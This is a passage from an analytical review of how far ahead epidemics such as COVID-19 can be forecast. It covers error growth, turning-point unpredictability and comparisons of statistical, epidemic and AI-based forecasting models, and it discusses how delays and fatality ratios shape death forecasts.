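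The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb drew a different conclusion from the same failures. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) explains that Ioannidis thinks policymakers need forecasts but have had unreliable ones, while Taleb objects to using any single number for a quantity that can take such extreme values. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that serious modellers publish a whole distribution. Taleb's objection applies best to forecasts of how many people a new pandemic will kill. It applies less to next week's deaths in an epidemic already under way, because this week's deaths limit how extreme they can be.

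### How quickly errors grow

The third step of the argument, that small errors become large, can be made exact. Suppose a forecaster knows today's growth rate perfectly, but every day it takes a random step with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The logarithm of incidence h days from now is today's value plus the sum of the next h daily growth rates. Tomorrow's step affects all h of those rates, the next day's step affects h − 1 of them, and the last step affects only one. Because the steps are independent, their variances add:

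variance of log incidence = σ² × (h² + (h − 1)² + … + 1²) = σ² × h(h + 1)(2h + 1) / 6.

For h = 14, the sum of squares is 1,015. With σ = 0.01, or one percentage point of daily growth, the standard deviation is 0.01 × √1,015 = 0.32. The 95% range therefore runs from the central forecast divided by e^(1.96 × 0.32), or about 1.9, to the central forecast multiplied by the same factor. The table gives this factor for other horizons and step sizes.

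| Days ahead | σ = 0.005 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 21 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| 28 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 31 |

If σ is 0.01 and the central forecast is 1,000 cases a day, the range is 790 to 1,260 after one week and 180 to 5,590 after four weeks. Uncertainty about today's R would widen the range further.

The range reaches a factor of two in each direction after about 9 days if σ is 0.02, 15 days if it is 0.01 and 24 days if it is 0.005. Two weeks is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for a moderately unstable epidemic rather than a fixed threshold, and the limit should be longer in calm periods and shorter in turbulent ones.

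The formula is also too simple. Like the drifting SIR model, it gives sudden jumps almost no probability, so it may understate the risk of a large error next week. It may also overstate the uncertainty two months ahead, because a random walk can drift any distance, whereas real growth rates tend to return towards zero as people take precautions in a bad wave and relax afterwards.

### Many small changes in R

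*Epidemic Forecast Follies* (Krapivsky and Redner, 2023) applies similar reasoning to whole epidemics. In its simplest model, one person is infected and R starts at 2.5. In each generation of infections, public health measures multiply R by a random number between 0.9 and 1, until R falls below 1. This usually takes about 18 generations. The most likely total is about 10,000 infections, but it can be a few thousand or more than 10 million. If the random number is between 0.95 and 1 instead, the epidemic lasts about twice as long and typically infects 7,000 times as many people.

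In a second version, people relax whenever R is below 1, and R is then multiplied by a random number between 0.9 and 1.2. The epidemic then typically lasts 400 generations, and its waves differ greatly from run to run. The two physicists conclude that large uncertainty is intrinsic when disease and social pressures interact.

Krapivsky and Redner's model implies much less uncertainty over two weeks, though. Two weeks is about three generations of COVID-19, so the same sum of squares is only 3² + 2² + 1² = 14. Random numbers between 0.9 and 1 vary by about 3%, so the 95% range after three generations is a factor of only about 1.25 in each direction. With the larger steps of the relaxation phase, it is about 1.8. An epidemic can therefore have an unpredictable final size and still be fairly predictable two weeks ahead. Krapivsky and Redner also say that their model has little connection to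 the actual processes of an epidemic, and that some forecasting models were useful early in the pandemic.

### Slower growth without a peak

In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) ask whether anyone can precisely forecast the turning point of an epidemic that is still spreading. Their abstract begins "No, they can't." *PNAS*, which published the paper, also published a commentary by Claus Wilke and Carl Bergstrom with the milder title *Predicting an epidemic trajectory is difficult*.

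Castro and colleagues add a confined group to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, because they have essential jobs or stop complying. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially.
2. Confinement gradually lowers R from its initial value R₀ towards R₀ × p/(p + q).
3. If that final value is below one, infections peak and decline. If it is above one, growth slows but then continues at a lower exponential rate until immunity stops it.
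4. The curve bends in both cases, so a slowdown does not prove that a peak is coming.
5. Close to the threshold, the data before a peak fit both outcomes.

With the model's fitted values for Spain, an epidemic that will peak and one that will keep growing can look similar at first. In one case Castro and colleagues use, 0.7% of confined people leave confinement each day, and infections never peak without immunity. If only 0.3% left, infections would peak 87 days after confinement began. But after 18 days, the number of infectious people would differ by only 6% between the two cases, which is easy to miss in noisy data. The difference would be 25% after 32 days, and after 60 days the higher number would be more than double the lower.

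With Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, the model gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak and a 74% chance that it would only slow the spread. Spain tightened the lockdown the next day, and the peak came around 18 April. One outcome cannot show whether 26% was a good estimate, especially since the measures changed. After the peak, the data departed from the model's most likely forecast about two weeks into the forecast, and the predicted dates for active cases to fall below 1,000 still spanned about three months.

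Better data would not remove the problem. Castro and colleagues generated data from the model itself, with no noise or missing cases, and fitted the model to the growth phase, but the possible paths still spread widely. Adding more data did not always narrow the range, although the American Physical Society describes another study in which it did.

This is a strong argument against forecasting the date of a peak from a bending curve, but a weaker one against forecasting counts two weeks ahead. In the example above, someone on day 18 who wrongly assumed the higher departure rate would overestimate infections by about 25% two weeks later, and a sensible interval would include that error. The fitted values are also strange. Taken literally, they imply that people stay infectious for 48 days and infect about 20 others, because the model was fitted to official active cases, which include people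 long after they stop infecting anyone. Castro and colleagues accept that such parameters are only "effective", but this makes it harder to tell how much of the uncertainty comes from the epidemic and how much from their model.

### Why turning points are hardest

At a turning point the growth rate crosses zero, so a forecaster has to estimate the current growth rate and predict how it will change. If infections are growing by 4% a day and that rate falls by 0.2 percentage points daily, the peak is 20 days away, compared with 40 days if the rate falls by 0.1 points. If the growth rate also moved randomly in daily steps of one percentage point, a forecaster could not tell these two rates of decline apart from ten days of data.

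Marsland and Mehta tested this on Italian deaths, using the same type of curve as IHME but without its assumptions about Wuhan and social distancing. They fitted it to data ending 15, 13, 10 and 5 days before the peak. The earliest fit gave almost no information about the date of the peak or the final death toll, and prediction remained difficult until a few days before the peak. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that turning points in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak could be identified only 5 to 10 days after they had happened.

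Some forecasts have succeeded, but they gave little warning. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* correctly predicted a turning point on 13 April 2022, in a forecast finished on 10 April.

An epidemic often changes direction because of something the counts don't include, such as a lockdown, a change in behaviour or a new variant like the one that made Young and Chen's forecast fail. People also react to old information, and Stanford researchers explain in *How behaviors complicate epidemic outcomes* that this delay can make an epidemic's course erratic.

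### Forecasts that change behaviour

An alarming epidemic forecast may persuade people to stay at home, which would reduce the infections it predicted. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, added this feedback to an SIR model. Compared with no response, the peak was about 8% lower when people reduced their contacts in response to current infections, and about 12% lower when they responded to a forecast of the peak. Forecasts that were too high lowered the peak further, and forecasts that were too low raised it.

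These percentages depend on the model's parameters. The model also assumes that people listen to forecasts, so it cannot show how many do. A dramatic national projection may well change policy. Record and Pershing note that the US and UK governments took significant action only after Imperial College projected millions of deaths without social distancing. A routine two-week forecast for one state probably has much less influence.

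The feedback makes forecasts hard to judge. If deaths stay far below a forecast, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have prompted the measures that prevented the deaths. LSE's *How models change the world and what we should do about it* (2021) suggests also judging models by how well they steer the public and policymakers, comparing them to a doctor who warns a patient to stop drinking. That standard suits a warning, but it gives forecasters an excuse for almost any overestimate. Ioannidis and colleagues feared this, and said it would be the "worst nightmare" if scientists attributed the whole gap between predictions and outcomes to prolonged lockdowns.

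The excuse that publishing a forecast changed the outcome is weak at short horizons. Because infections are reported with a delay, a forecast published today can hardly affect the cases reported over the next week, though it can affect those reported three or four weeks from now.

### In defence of forecasting

Wide intervals can be useful even if the error formula is right. Suppose a region has 100 hospital admissions a day, can handle 150, and has a growth rate that is zero today and drifts with σ = 0.01. The chance of more than 150 admissions is negligible on day 7, about 10% on day 14 and about 32% on day 28. A hospital manager who can cheaply keep a spare ward ready may want to do so at 10%, while someone deciding whether to cancel cancer operations would want a higher probability. Both can decide without knowing the exact number of admissions, but they need accurate probabilities, which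 forecasts in spring 2020 often failed to provide.

The sceptics' recommendations are close to this view. Ioannidis and colleagues want forecasters to model whole distributions, share data and code, and keep checking models against outcomes. They also think abandoning epidemic forecasting would be unrealistic and even undesirable. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog discusses their paper under the more accurate title *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020).

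Forecasters also point out that most weeks do not contain a turning point. If a region has two waves a year and forecasts fail for three weeks around each peak and trough, they can still work in the other 40 weeks. Sceptics will answer that anyone can extend a steady trend, and that only the other 12 weeks matter. This is only partly fair, because during steady growth a hospital still needs to know whether it will run out of beds in one week or three, and people are bad at extending exponential curves by eye.

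In *Backtesting the predictability of COVID-19*, Gordeev, Singer and colleagues (2020) refitted simple models every day for 253 regions and forecast cumulative cases 7 and 28 days ahead. Errors fell by a factor of about 3.5 over some 15 days in March, then declined slowly. This is weaker evidence than it looks that cases became more predictable, because the errors, like those of Doornik and colleagues, are relative to cumulative totals. Even a forecast of no new cases would improve by this measure as the totals grew.

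### What would change each side's mind

Sceptics can usefully claim that forecasts beyond two weeks are either badly calibrated or too vague to help. Saying that nobody can calculate the date of a peak with certainty is less useful, because few forecasters say they can. Real-time forecasts from many places could refute the first claim if their three- and four-week intervals contained about the stated share of outcomes, including around turning points, and if they scored clearly better than a baseline. Forecasters could also publish the probability that cases will peak within the next two weeks. If peaks followed about 70% of the forecasts that gave a 70% probability, and forecasters gave such high probabilities reasonably often, Castro and colleagues would be too pessimistic.

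Forecasters should give up on longer horizons if their prediction intervals still contain too few of the actual outcomes after several waves to learn from, or if widening the intervals enough to fix this makes the forecasts no better than the baseline. A good average score is not enough if it comes entirely from quiet weeks. But missing one peak in the central forecast is weak evidence against a model, since peaks given a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time.

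## Does epidemic theory improve the forecast?

Banholzer and colleagues compared two epidemic models with three purely statistical ones, using the same data, to test whether knowing how infections spread improves forecasts.

### Five models in six states

Banholzer and colleagues tested the models retrospectively in Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York. For every Sunday in the 51 weeks from 15 March 2020, they fitted each model to the previous 56 days of reported cases and forecast the next 14 days. They summed the daily values into weekly totals and scored the logarithm of incidence with the CRPS, separately for one and two weeks ahead.

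The epidemic models were EpiEstim and EpiNow2. The three statistical models work with the logarithm of daily cases:

- SARIMA (seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average) tracks how much log cases have changed since the same weekday a week earlier. It predicts the next value of that change from the latest one and from recent forecast errors.
- Prophet, a free package from Facebook, fits a trend made of straight lines that join at dates when the growth rate changed. It adds a weekly pattern and extends the last line into the future.
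- A Gaussian process treats the series as a random curve and specifies how strongly values on different days are correlated. Here the curve was the sum of a slow trend, faster variation and a weekly cycle.

| Model | Error (CRPS) | Prediction intervals | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | lowest | good coverage, somewhat wide | too low |
| SARIMA | middle | too narrow | little |
| EpiEstim | middle | too narrow | too high |
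| EpiNow2 | middle | good coverage, widest of all | little |
| Prophet | highest | too narrow | little |

The five models had similar scores one week ahead. The differences were clearer two weeks ahead. The Gaussian process had the lowest error in all six states, but its lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim was still not statistically significant.

Banholzer and colleagues also sorted each state's epidemic by hand into five phases, from exponential increase through plateau to exponential decline. The Gaussian process did particularly well while cases were falling, because its forecasts started falling sooner around a peak. In Arizona, most of the two-week forecasts overshot the January 2021 peak and missed the decline that followed.

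A separate test measured how well the models identified hotspots, weeks in which cases rose by at least 25%. After periods with few cases were excluded, a quarter of the remaining observations were hotspots. All three statistical models did better than the two epidemic models, and Prophet did best. Prophet could do best on this test despite having the worst CRPS because the hotspot measure depends only on whether hotspots get higher probabilities than other weeks, so a model that exaggerates every rise can still score well.

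### How much theory was at stake

Banholzer and colleagues conclude that knowledge of disease dynamics does not improve short-term forecasts of incidence. That is fair for these five models, but some of them make similar assumptions. Prophet extends log cases in a straight line, which means a constant growth rate, and EpiEstim projects nearly the same growth by holding R constant. EpiEstim also uses the generation interval, but this makes little difference when growth is steady, and the version tested did not correct for immunity.

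The models differ more in how they project growth after the last day of data. EpiEstim keeps R at its latest estimate for both weeks of the forecast, so growth continues, whereas in SARIMA's forecasts it usually fades. Suppose cases have risen by 30% in a week, to 1,000 a day. If growth continues at that rate, there will be 1,300 a day after one week and 1,690 after two. If SARIMA's estimated coefficient shrinks the weekly change in log cases by a tenth every day, the forecasts are about 1,130 and 1,200.

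The Gaussian process behaves similarly. In the version that scored best, the faster part of the curve has a correlation of 0.61 between days a week apart but only 0.14 between days two weeks apart, so a recent surge has much less influence on the second week of the forecast. This probably explains why it does well after peaks and why it tends to forecast too few cases. A renewal model could do the same with EpiNow2's option of returning R to its long-run average, so part of the statistical model's apparent advantage may come just from damping recent trends.

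EpiEstim's prior for R may also have made its forecasts less accurate. Banholzer and colleagues used a prior with a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04, which carries as much weight as about 750 cases. If the software applied it to every weekly estimate, as it normally does, a state with 500 cases a day and a true R of 0.8 would get an estimate of about 0.84, making the forecast for day 14 more than a tenth too high. The effect disappears when there are thousands of cases a day, but it is consistent with EpiEstim's upward bias.

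Other features of the design matter less. The case counts came from January 2022, so they included corrections that forecasters did not have at the time, but all five models had this advantage. Banholzer and colleagues also chose each model's settings by its score on the same forecasts. This would usually make the more adjustable models look better than they are, but the settings made little difference.

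The small number of waves is a bigger limitation. There were about 300 forecasts at each horizon, but the states went through the winter wave at about the same time, so the test contains few independent turning points. The test also covers only cases, and theory might help more with deaths, where the delay from infection is longer.

Banholzer and colleagues defend epidemic models for other purposes, such as estimating the effects of a vaccination campaign or a new variant. A SARIMA model has no term for a vaccine, so it can't be used to estimate a vaccination campaign's effects. That is a good reason to build epidemic models, but, as in the earlier example of the town, good forecasts don't validate them for that purpose.

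They also cite a study of Germany and Poland in which the combined forecasts of human participants were more accurate than those of epidemic models, which often overshot the peaks. They suggest that people could account for restrictions that were just starting. If so, the models lacked information about those restrictions, which neither a generation interval nor a better statistical trend would have supplied.

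### Learning from other epidemics

A neural network can learn from thousands of past series how waves tend to rise and fall, without an equation for transmission. A time-series foundation model is a network trained on a large collection of series and then reused for new ones. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, compared 17 neural forecasting models, including several of this kind, on influenza rather than COVID-19. The models forecast the share of outpatient visits for flu-like illness in ten US regions, one to four weeks ahead. The researchers tested them on later years held back from training, using each series as it stood on the forecast date, without later revisions.

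The table gives mean squared errors for some of the models. ARIMA is SARIMA without the seasonal part. PatchTST is a network that processes a series in short segments.

| Model | One week | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 1.981 |
| Chronos, best version | 0.151 | 1.247 |
| Time-LLM | 0.394 | 1.050 |
| PatchTST, trained on flu-like illness only | 0.129 | 0.722 |
| PatchTST, first trained on flu hospitalizations | 0.124 | 0.678 |
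| MultiFoundationCore | 0.118 | 0.627 |

ARIMA is nearly as accurate as the best model one week ahead, but four weeks ahead its squared error is three times the best model's. MultiFoundationCore, which Jafari and colleagues developed earlier, combines several pretrained networks. Chronos and Time-LLM adapt methods from language models, and the team thinks turning numbers into word-like units loses information about level and slope. Time-LLM used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so its poor result is weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

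The comparison included no epidemic model, so we can't tell from it whether theory would have done even better. Its results may also not carry over to a new disease. Flu returns every winter, and the networks had about twenty years of seasons to learn from, while a forecaster in spring 2020 had a few weeks of COVID-19 data. When Jafari and colleagues forecast flu hospitalizations with only about three years of data, a tiny network had an average error of 0.0026 on the normalized data, compared with 0.0036 for PatchTST.

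Extra training on another epidemic, which could make up for missing history, reduced PatchTST's error only slightly. Its average error over the four weeks was 0.439 without extra training, 0.412 with flu hospitalizations, 0.419 with COVID-19 deaths and 0.422 with California road traffic. The network seems to have learned mostly general patterns in time series and little specific to contagion. The study scored only point forecasts, not prediction intervals.

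### Forecasts from language models

Language models can also use information that doesn't come as numbers. In *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) further trained Meta's Llama 2 on US COVID-19 data to create PandemicLLM. For each state, it predicts the hospitalization trend one and three weeks ahead as one of five categories, from substantial decrease to substantial increase. A prompt of about 300 words describes the state's population, health system, vaccination, current restrictions and circulating variants. A small neural network adds the recent hospital figures.

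They tested it retrospectively on 50 states over 16 weeks from September 2022. The table gives the share of correct categories.

| Method | One week | Three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| PandemicLLM, largest version | 57.1% | 48.6% |
| GRU, a neural network | 46.8% | 37.8% |
| ARIMA | 41.6% | 36.7% |
| Baseline from the latest mix of state trends | 47.1% | 34.3% |

This comparison also had no epidemic model. The competing models used only numbers, so PandemicLLM's lead may come from its extra information. When Du and colleagues added facts about the new BQ.1 variant to the prompt, including how infectious it was and how well it evaded immunity, the medium-sized version's weighted error fell by an average of 28%. This suggests that epidemiological knowledge about a variant, described in words, can improve a forecast even if the renewal equation does not.

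The later journal version, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), extended the test to 19 months. According to the review *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025), the team trained three versions on progressively larger datasets and tested them over long periods without retraining. Retrospective tests of language models carry an extra risk, because the training text may describe the outcome. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, so its training text could have included reports of some of the waves it was later used to predict.

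In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts week by week on data from June 2021 to December 2022, revealing each week's outcomes only after the forecasts for all 50 states were fixed. PandemicLLM chose the right category 56.1% of the time overall, but its accuracy fell from 64.2% while the Omicron subvariant BA.2 dominated to 43.1% under the next one, BA.5. Their own system keeps a record of past forecasts and errors, draws rules from them and adds those rules to the prompt. It reached 62.9% overall and recovered from a change of variant in two weeks instead of five.

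Lu and colleagues also report an accuracy of 32.5% for the CDC ensemble, which combines many teams' forecasts, and only 13.9% under BA.5. Choosing among the five categories at random would give 20%. The ensemble's low score is probably due in large part to converting its numerical forecasts into categories, because a number just across a category boundary counts as entirely wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence that language models beat conventional forecasts. A category is also less useful to a hospital than a forecast of how many beds it will need.

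### Forecasting software written by AI

Google's system, called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), leaves the forecasting to ordinary programs and uses a language model to write them. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe how it works:

1. The language model writes a forecasting program from a description of the task and, optionally, of a known method.
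2. The system runs the program on past data and calculates its score.
3. A search algorithm picks a program to improve, favouring those that scored well but also trying neglected ones.
4. The language model rewrites that program, and the cycle repeats hundreds of times.

In one test, they forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season, for the current week and the next three. For each period, they selected a program by its score over the preceding six weeks. Their forecasts had an average weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC ensemble.

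Aygün and colleagues also asked for hybrids of existing methods, which bears more directly on the value of theory. Of 26 hybrids, 11 scored better than both of the methods they combined. One of these 11 combined a renewal model with an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from the ones before it. But the methods that appeared most often in the successful hybrids were that autoregressive model and a simple average for the time of year. With 26 hybrids scored on only three forecast dates, some would have done well by luck.

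All these tests were retrospective and used data from May 2025. Hospitals often report late, so the teams behind the CDC ensemble had to work with incomplete figures. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) grouped the forecasts by how much the latest data point had changed after the forecast date. A ratio below 1 means Google's forecasts had the better WIS.

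| Later revision of the latest data point | Google's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| more than 25% | 0.69 |

Google's programs and the ensemble performed equally well where the data had barely changed. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of Google's advantage. In those cases, the ensemble had used badly wrong figures, while Google's programs had used the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk attribute virtually the whole gain to this leak of corrected data, and the pattern in the table supports them. They still consider it impressive to match the ensemble.

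Google then tested a revised system by submitting forecasts in real time during the 2025–26 season, as described in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026). The system combined many machine-written models instead of selecting one. It consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, a common respiratory virus. According to Bracher and Funk, it ranked first on the leader board for all three.

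AI can therefore write forecasting software at least as good as the combined work of expert teams. The programs are likely to improve as language models do. On a separate flu task, programs written with Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a WIS of 93 on the validation data (lower is better), and those written with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 73.

Martinson and colleagues combined different kinds of models in their winning ensemble, and used an automated judge to check that programs followed their intended theories. The ensemble's success doesn't show whether epidemic theory helps, because it could come from the epidemic models, the statistical models or the averaging.

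### An experiment that would settle it

The evidence so far suggests that the renewal equation does little to improve forecasts of cases one or two weeks ahead. Testing whether this is true of epidemic theory in general would require comparing models that differ only in their theory. In most existing comparisons, the models also differ in their damping, noise distribution or data.

A team could start with a statistical model in which the growth rate drifts and gradually returns to zero. It would then build a second version with a generation interval, a third that also corrects for immunity and a fourth that also includes information about variants. All four would have the same weekday effects and the same allowance for noise. The team would fix the settings in advance and publish forecasts from every version each week, using only the data available that day. The difference in score between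 one version and the next would show how much each piece of theory improved the forecast, if at all. Writing and maintaining four matched models for several diseases used to be a lot of work, but a system like Google's could do much of it.

The test would need several waves in places whose epidemics rise and fall at different times, and separate scores for cases and deaths. Average scores could hide the benefit of theory, which should be greatest in two situations. One is the first weeks of a new disease, when a statistical model has almost no data to train on but doctors may already have estimated the generation interval. Martinson and colleagues' system coped with scarce data for RSV, but RSV is a known virus that returns every year. The other is a very large wave, in which immunity slows growth before the recent counts show it. If the versions with theory scored no better even in these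 situations, forecasters could leave it out of short-term forecasts and keep it for scenarios.

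## Why deaths may be predictable further ahead than cases

Most of the people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks already have the virus. A forecaster who knew how many people had caught it and what share of them would die could calculate much of the coming death toll without predicting any new infections. But both numbers are uncertain, and the share who die can change quickly.

### How the delay helps

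Expected deaths on day t are

D_t = Σ f × π_s × I_(t−s), where the sum runs over s = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Here I_(t−s) is the number of new infections s days earlier, f is the fatality ratio (the share of infected people who die), and π_s is the share of those deaths that come s days after infection. The formula resembles the renewal equation, but deaths don't cause further deaths, so an error in f does not compound. If f is 10% too high, the death forecast is 10% too high at every horizon.

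Suppose a disease kills 1% of the people who catch it. Of those who die, 30% die two weeks after infection, 50% after three weeks and 20% after four. If 20,000 people caught it four weeks ago, 30,000 three weeks ago and 40,000 two weeks ago, expected deaths this week are 0.01 × (0.3 × 40,000 + 0.5 × 30,000 + 0.2 × 20,000) = 310. Expected deaths in each of the next two weeks also depend only on infections up to now, but from the third week on, the forecaster has to predict infections too.

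Real delays from infection to death vary more, so the share of deaths that come from people already infected falls gradually as the forecast reaches further ahead. If infections hold steady at I a day and a fraction f of them are fatal, expected deaths h days from now are f × I. Of these, f × I × (π_h + π_(h+1) + …) are among people infected by today, where π_k is the probability that a death comes k days after infection. Dividing the second number by the first shows that the share is the probability that the delay is at least h days.

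Unwin, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *State-level tracking of COVID-19 in the United States*, assume an average of 5.1 days from infection to symptoms and 17.8 days from symptoms to death. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* uses data from European patients who fell ill between July and November 2020. Its averages are 5.5 days from infection to symptoms, 5.3 days from symptoms to a reported case, and 18.6 days from symptoms to a reported death. If infections are steady, these distributions give the following shares.

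| Days ahead | Deaths, Unwin and colleagues' delays | Deaths, European delays | Cases, European delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99% | 94% | 70% |
| 14 | 84% | 74% | 25% |
| 21 | 53% | 51% | 6% |

With the European delays, deaths three weeks ahead depend on future infections about as much as cases ten days ahead do. The two columns for deaths differ at 14 days mainly because the European delays vary more, so more people die quickly. *Inference of COVID-19 epidemiological distributions from Brazilian hospital data* puts the average time from symptoms to death at 15.2 days, and this shorter delay lowers the shares to about 67% at 14 days and 40% at 21.

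Growth in infections also lowers the shares, because future infections then outnumber past ones, so the delay helps least when an epidemic is growing fast. If infections grow at a rate r, the shares are calculated from π_s e^(−rs) instead of π_s. With the European delays and infections doubling every two weeks, people already infected account for only about 55% of deaths and about a sixth of cases 14 days ahead. If infections are halving every two weeks, the shares are about 91% for deaths and more than a third for cases.

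### Infected but not yet counted

Many of the people already infected have not been tested yet. *Estimating age-specific COVID-19 fatality risk and time to death* found that deaths in Australia came an average of 18.1 days after diagnosis, with 90% coming within about five weeks. If cases are steady and delays follow that distribution, a little over half of the people who die two weeks from now have already tested positive. The European delays give about 40%, if the waits for a test result and for death are independent. The forecaster has to infer the remaining deaths from the recent trend.

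The lag between infection and death doesn't help a forecaster who has only death counts. Today's infections lead to deaths about three weeks from now, but the latest deaths reflect infections from about three weeks ago, so the forecaster still has to project the epidemic from then to today.

Other early signals, such as Google searches, can also help. In *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States*, the most useful searches preceded deaths by much longer than they preceded cases. For case forecasts more than two weeks ahead, most of the useful searches had not happened yet. An earlier search-based method was more accurate than a naive forecast of cases one and two weeks ahead, but less accurate three weeks ahead.

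### Three-week forecasts for US states

Unwin and colleagues, at Imperial College London, built the deaths formula into a renewal model of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. In the model, R depends on Google's mobility data and on a weekly term for changes that the mobility data don't capture. They base the fatality ratio f on each state's age structure and let it vary around that value with a standard deviation of 10%. They estimate infections mainly from deaths, but from 11 May 2020, when the country was doing more than 375,000 tests a day, they also use reported cases.

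Unwin and colleagues forecast daily deaths for three weeks from 1 May, 15 May and 1 June 2020, holding mobility and the weekly term constant. Their baseline was a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the previous 31 days of data and extended forward. The epidemic model did worse than the baseline for the forecast starting 1 May, better for 15 May and about the same for 1 June. They describe the coverage of the model's intervals as good, but the baseline's intervals also had good coverage, especially in June.

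They also report a median error of 9.9% in cumulative deaths after three weeks. Like Doornik and colleagues' percentages, this error looks small because it is measured against a running total.

So the formula did not give the model a clear advantage at the horizon where it should have helped. This is likely because deaths were changing slowly enough for a straight line to forecast them well, and because the model had little information about recent infections. Unwin and colleagues attribute the poor forecasts from 1 May to the lack of case data and conclude that including cases helps. They are probably right, but the forecasts from 15 May used only five days of cases, and three dates are too few to separate the effect of cases from luck. The MechBayes comparison is better evidence because the same forecasts were rerun without case data.

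Comparisons with human forecasters offer a weaker hint that modelling the delay is useful. In Germany and Poland, human forecasters beat the models on cases but not on deaths, and the researchers suggested that the models benefited from representing delays. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* did not find the same pattern, but had too few observations to rule it out.

### From US cases to US deaths

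A forecaster can also link cases to deaths statistically, with a transfer function and no assumed delay. Analysts tried this on daily US counts from 24 July to 31 December 2021, using the Box-Jenkins method, a standard procedure for building ARIMA models:

1. Take logarithms of cases and deaths. For each day, calculate the change from the day before, then subtract the same change a week earlier. This removes the trend and the weekly cycle.
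2. Fit an ARIMA model to cases and use it to filter both series, so that patterns within each one don't create a false link between them.
3. Measure how strongly filtered deaths correlate with filtered cases on the same day, one day earlier, two days earlier and so on. These correlations determine the delay and the form of the transfer function.
4. Model the remaining errors, so that they no longer follow a pattern.

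The fitted model's errors, on the logarithmic scale, were about 14% smaller than those of the best ARIMA model that used deaths alone. This is weak evidence that cases give advance warning of deaths, because the estimated delay was zero. An unexpected 10% jump in cases raised expected deaths by about 6% on the same day. Hardly anyone dies on the day of their positive test, so this link probably reflects reporting. A health department that clears a backlog may add cases and deaths to the totals on the same day. Step 1 also removes most of the slow rises and falls that would reveal a delay of two or three weeks.

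Because the model has no delay between cases and deaths, it needs a forecast of cases from the first day. In a test on the last 30 days of 2021, the analysts instead supplied the actual cases, which a real forecaster would not have had. Young and Chen's model, which predicts deaths from the number of hospital patients with a 15-day delay, at least used data that would have been available.

### The fatality ratio changes

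The deaths formula also needs f, which depends heavily on who is infected. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months* (Eales, Haw and colleagues, 2023) compared deaths in England with a survey that tested random samples of the population. Between May and December 2020, about 5.4% of infected people aged 65 and over died, compared with 0.059% of younger people. At those rates, if the older group makes up 10% of infections, 0.59% of all infected people die. If its share falls to 5%, 0.33% die, so the same number of infections leads to 45% fewer deaths.

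Vaccination, immunity from earlier infections and better treatment also lowered the ratio. Ward, Fyles and colleagues (2024), in *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimate that it fell from 0.97% in January 2021 to 0.11% in November, or about 5% a week on average. A new variant can also raise the ratio, and they cite an estimate that Alpha carried a 73% higher risk of death than the original virus.

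The ratio fell fastest in early 2021, when England was vaccinating its oldest residents. Eales and colleagues estimated that it went from 1.31 times its 2020 baseline in January to 0.25 times in April, a fall of about 13% a week. A forecaster estimates f by dividing recent deaths by the infections that led to them, so a forecast of deaths three weeks ahead uses an estimate that is three weeks out of date. At that rate of decline, the delay would make the forecast about 50% too high, even with a perfect count of infections.

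The lag between positive survey swabs and deaths also shrank, from 26 days in 2020 to 18 days from September 2021. Eales and colleagues suggest that part of the drop may reflect people who died with the virus rather than from it, because so many people were infected. A model that still used the 26-day lag would have predicted peaks in deaths about a week late.

### Testing changes the ratio too

Many forecasters predict deaths without estimating infections, by multiplying past cases by a ratio of deaths to cases. One of Bhatia and colleagues' component models does this. *Predicting subnational incidence of COVID-19 cases and deaths in EU countries* (Robert, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) uses cases from three weeks earlier for France, Czechia and Italy. The ratio of deaths to cases is f/φ, where φ is the reporting rate, so it changes with testing even if the disease stays the same.

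In England, φ rose from about 20% in May and June 2020 to about 30% from August, after community testing began, according to Eales and colleagues. That rise alone would cut deaths per reported case by a third. φ averaged 58% in the first half of 2021 and 34% from September 2021.

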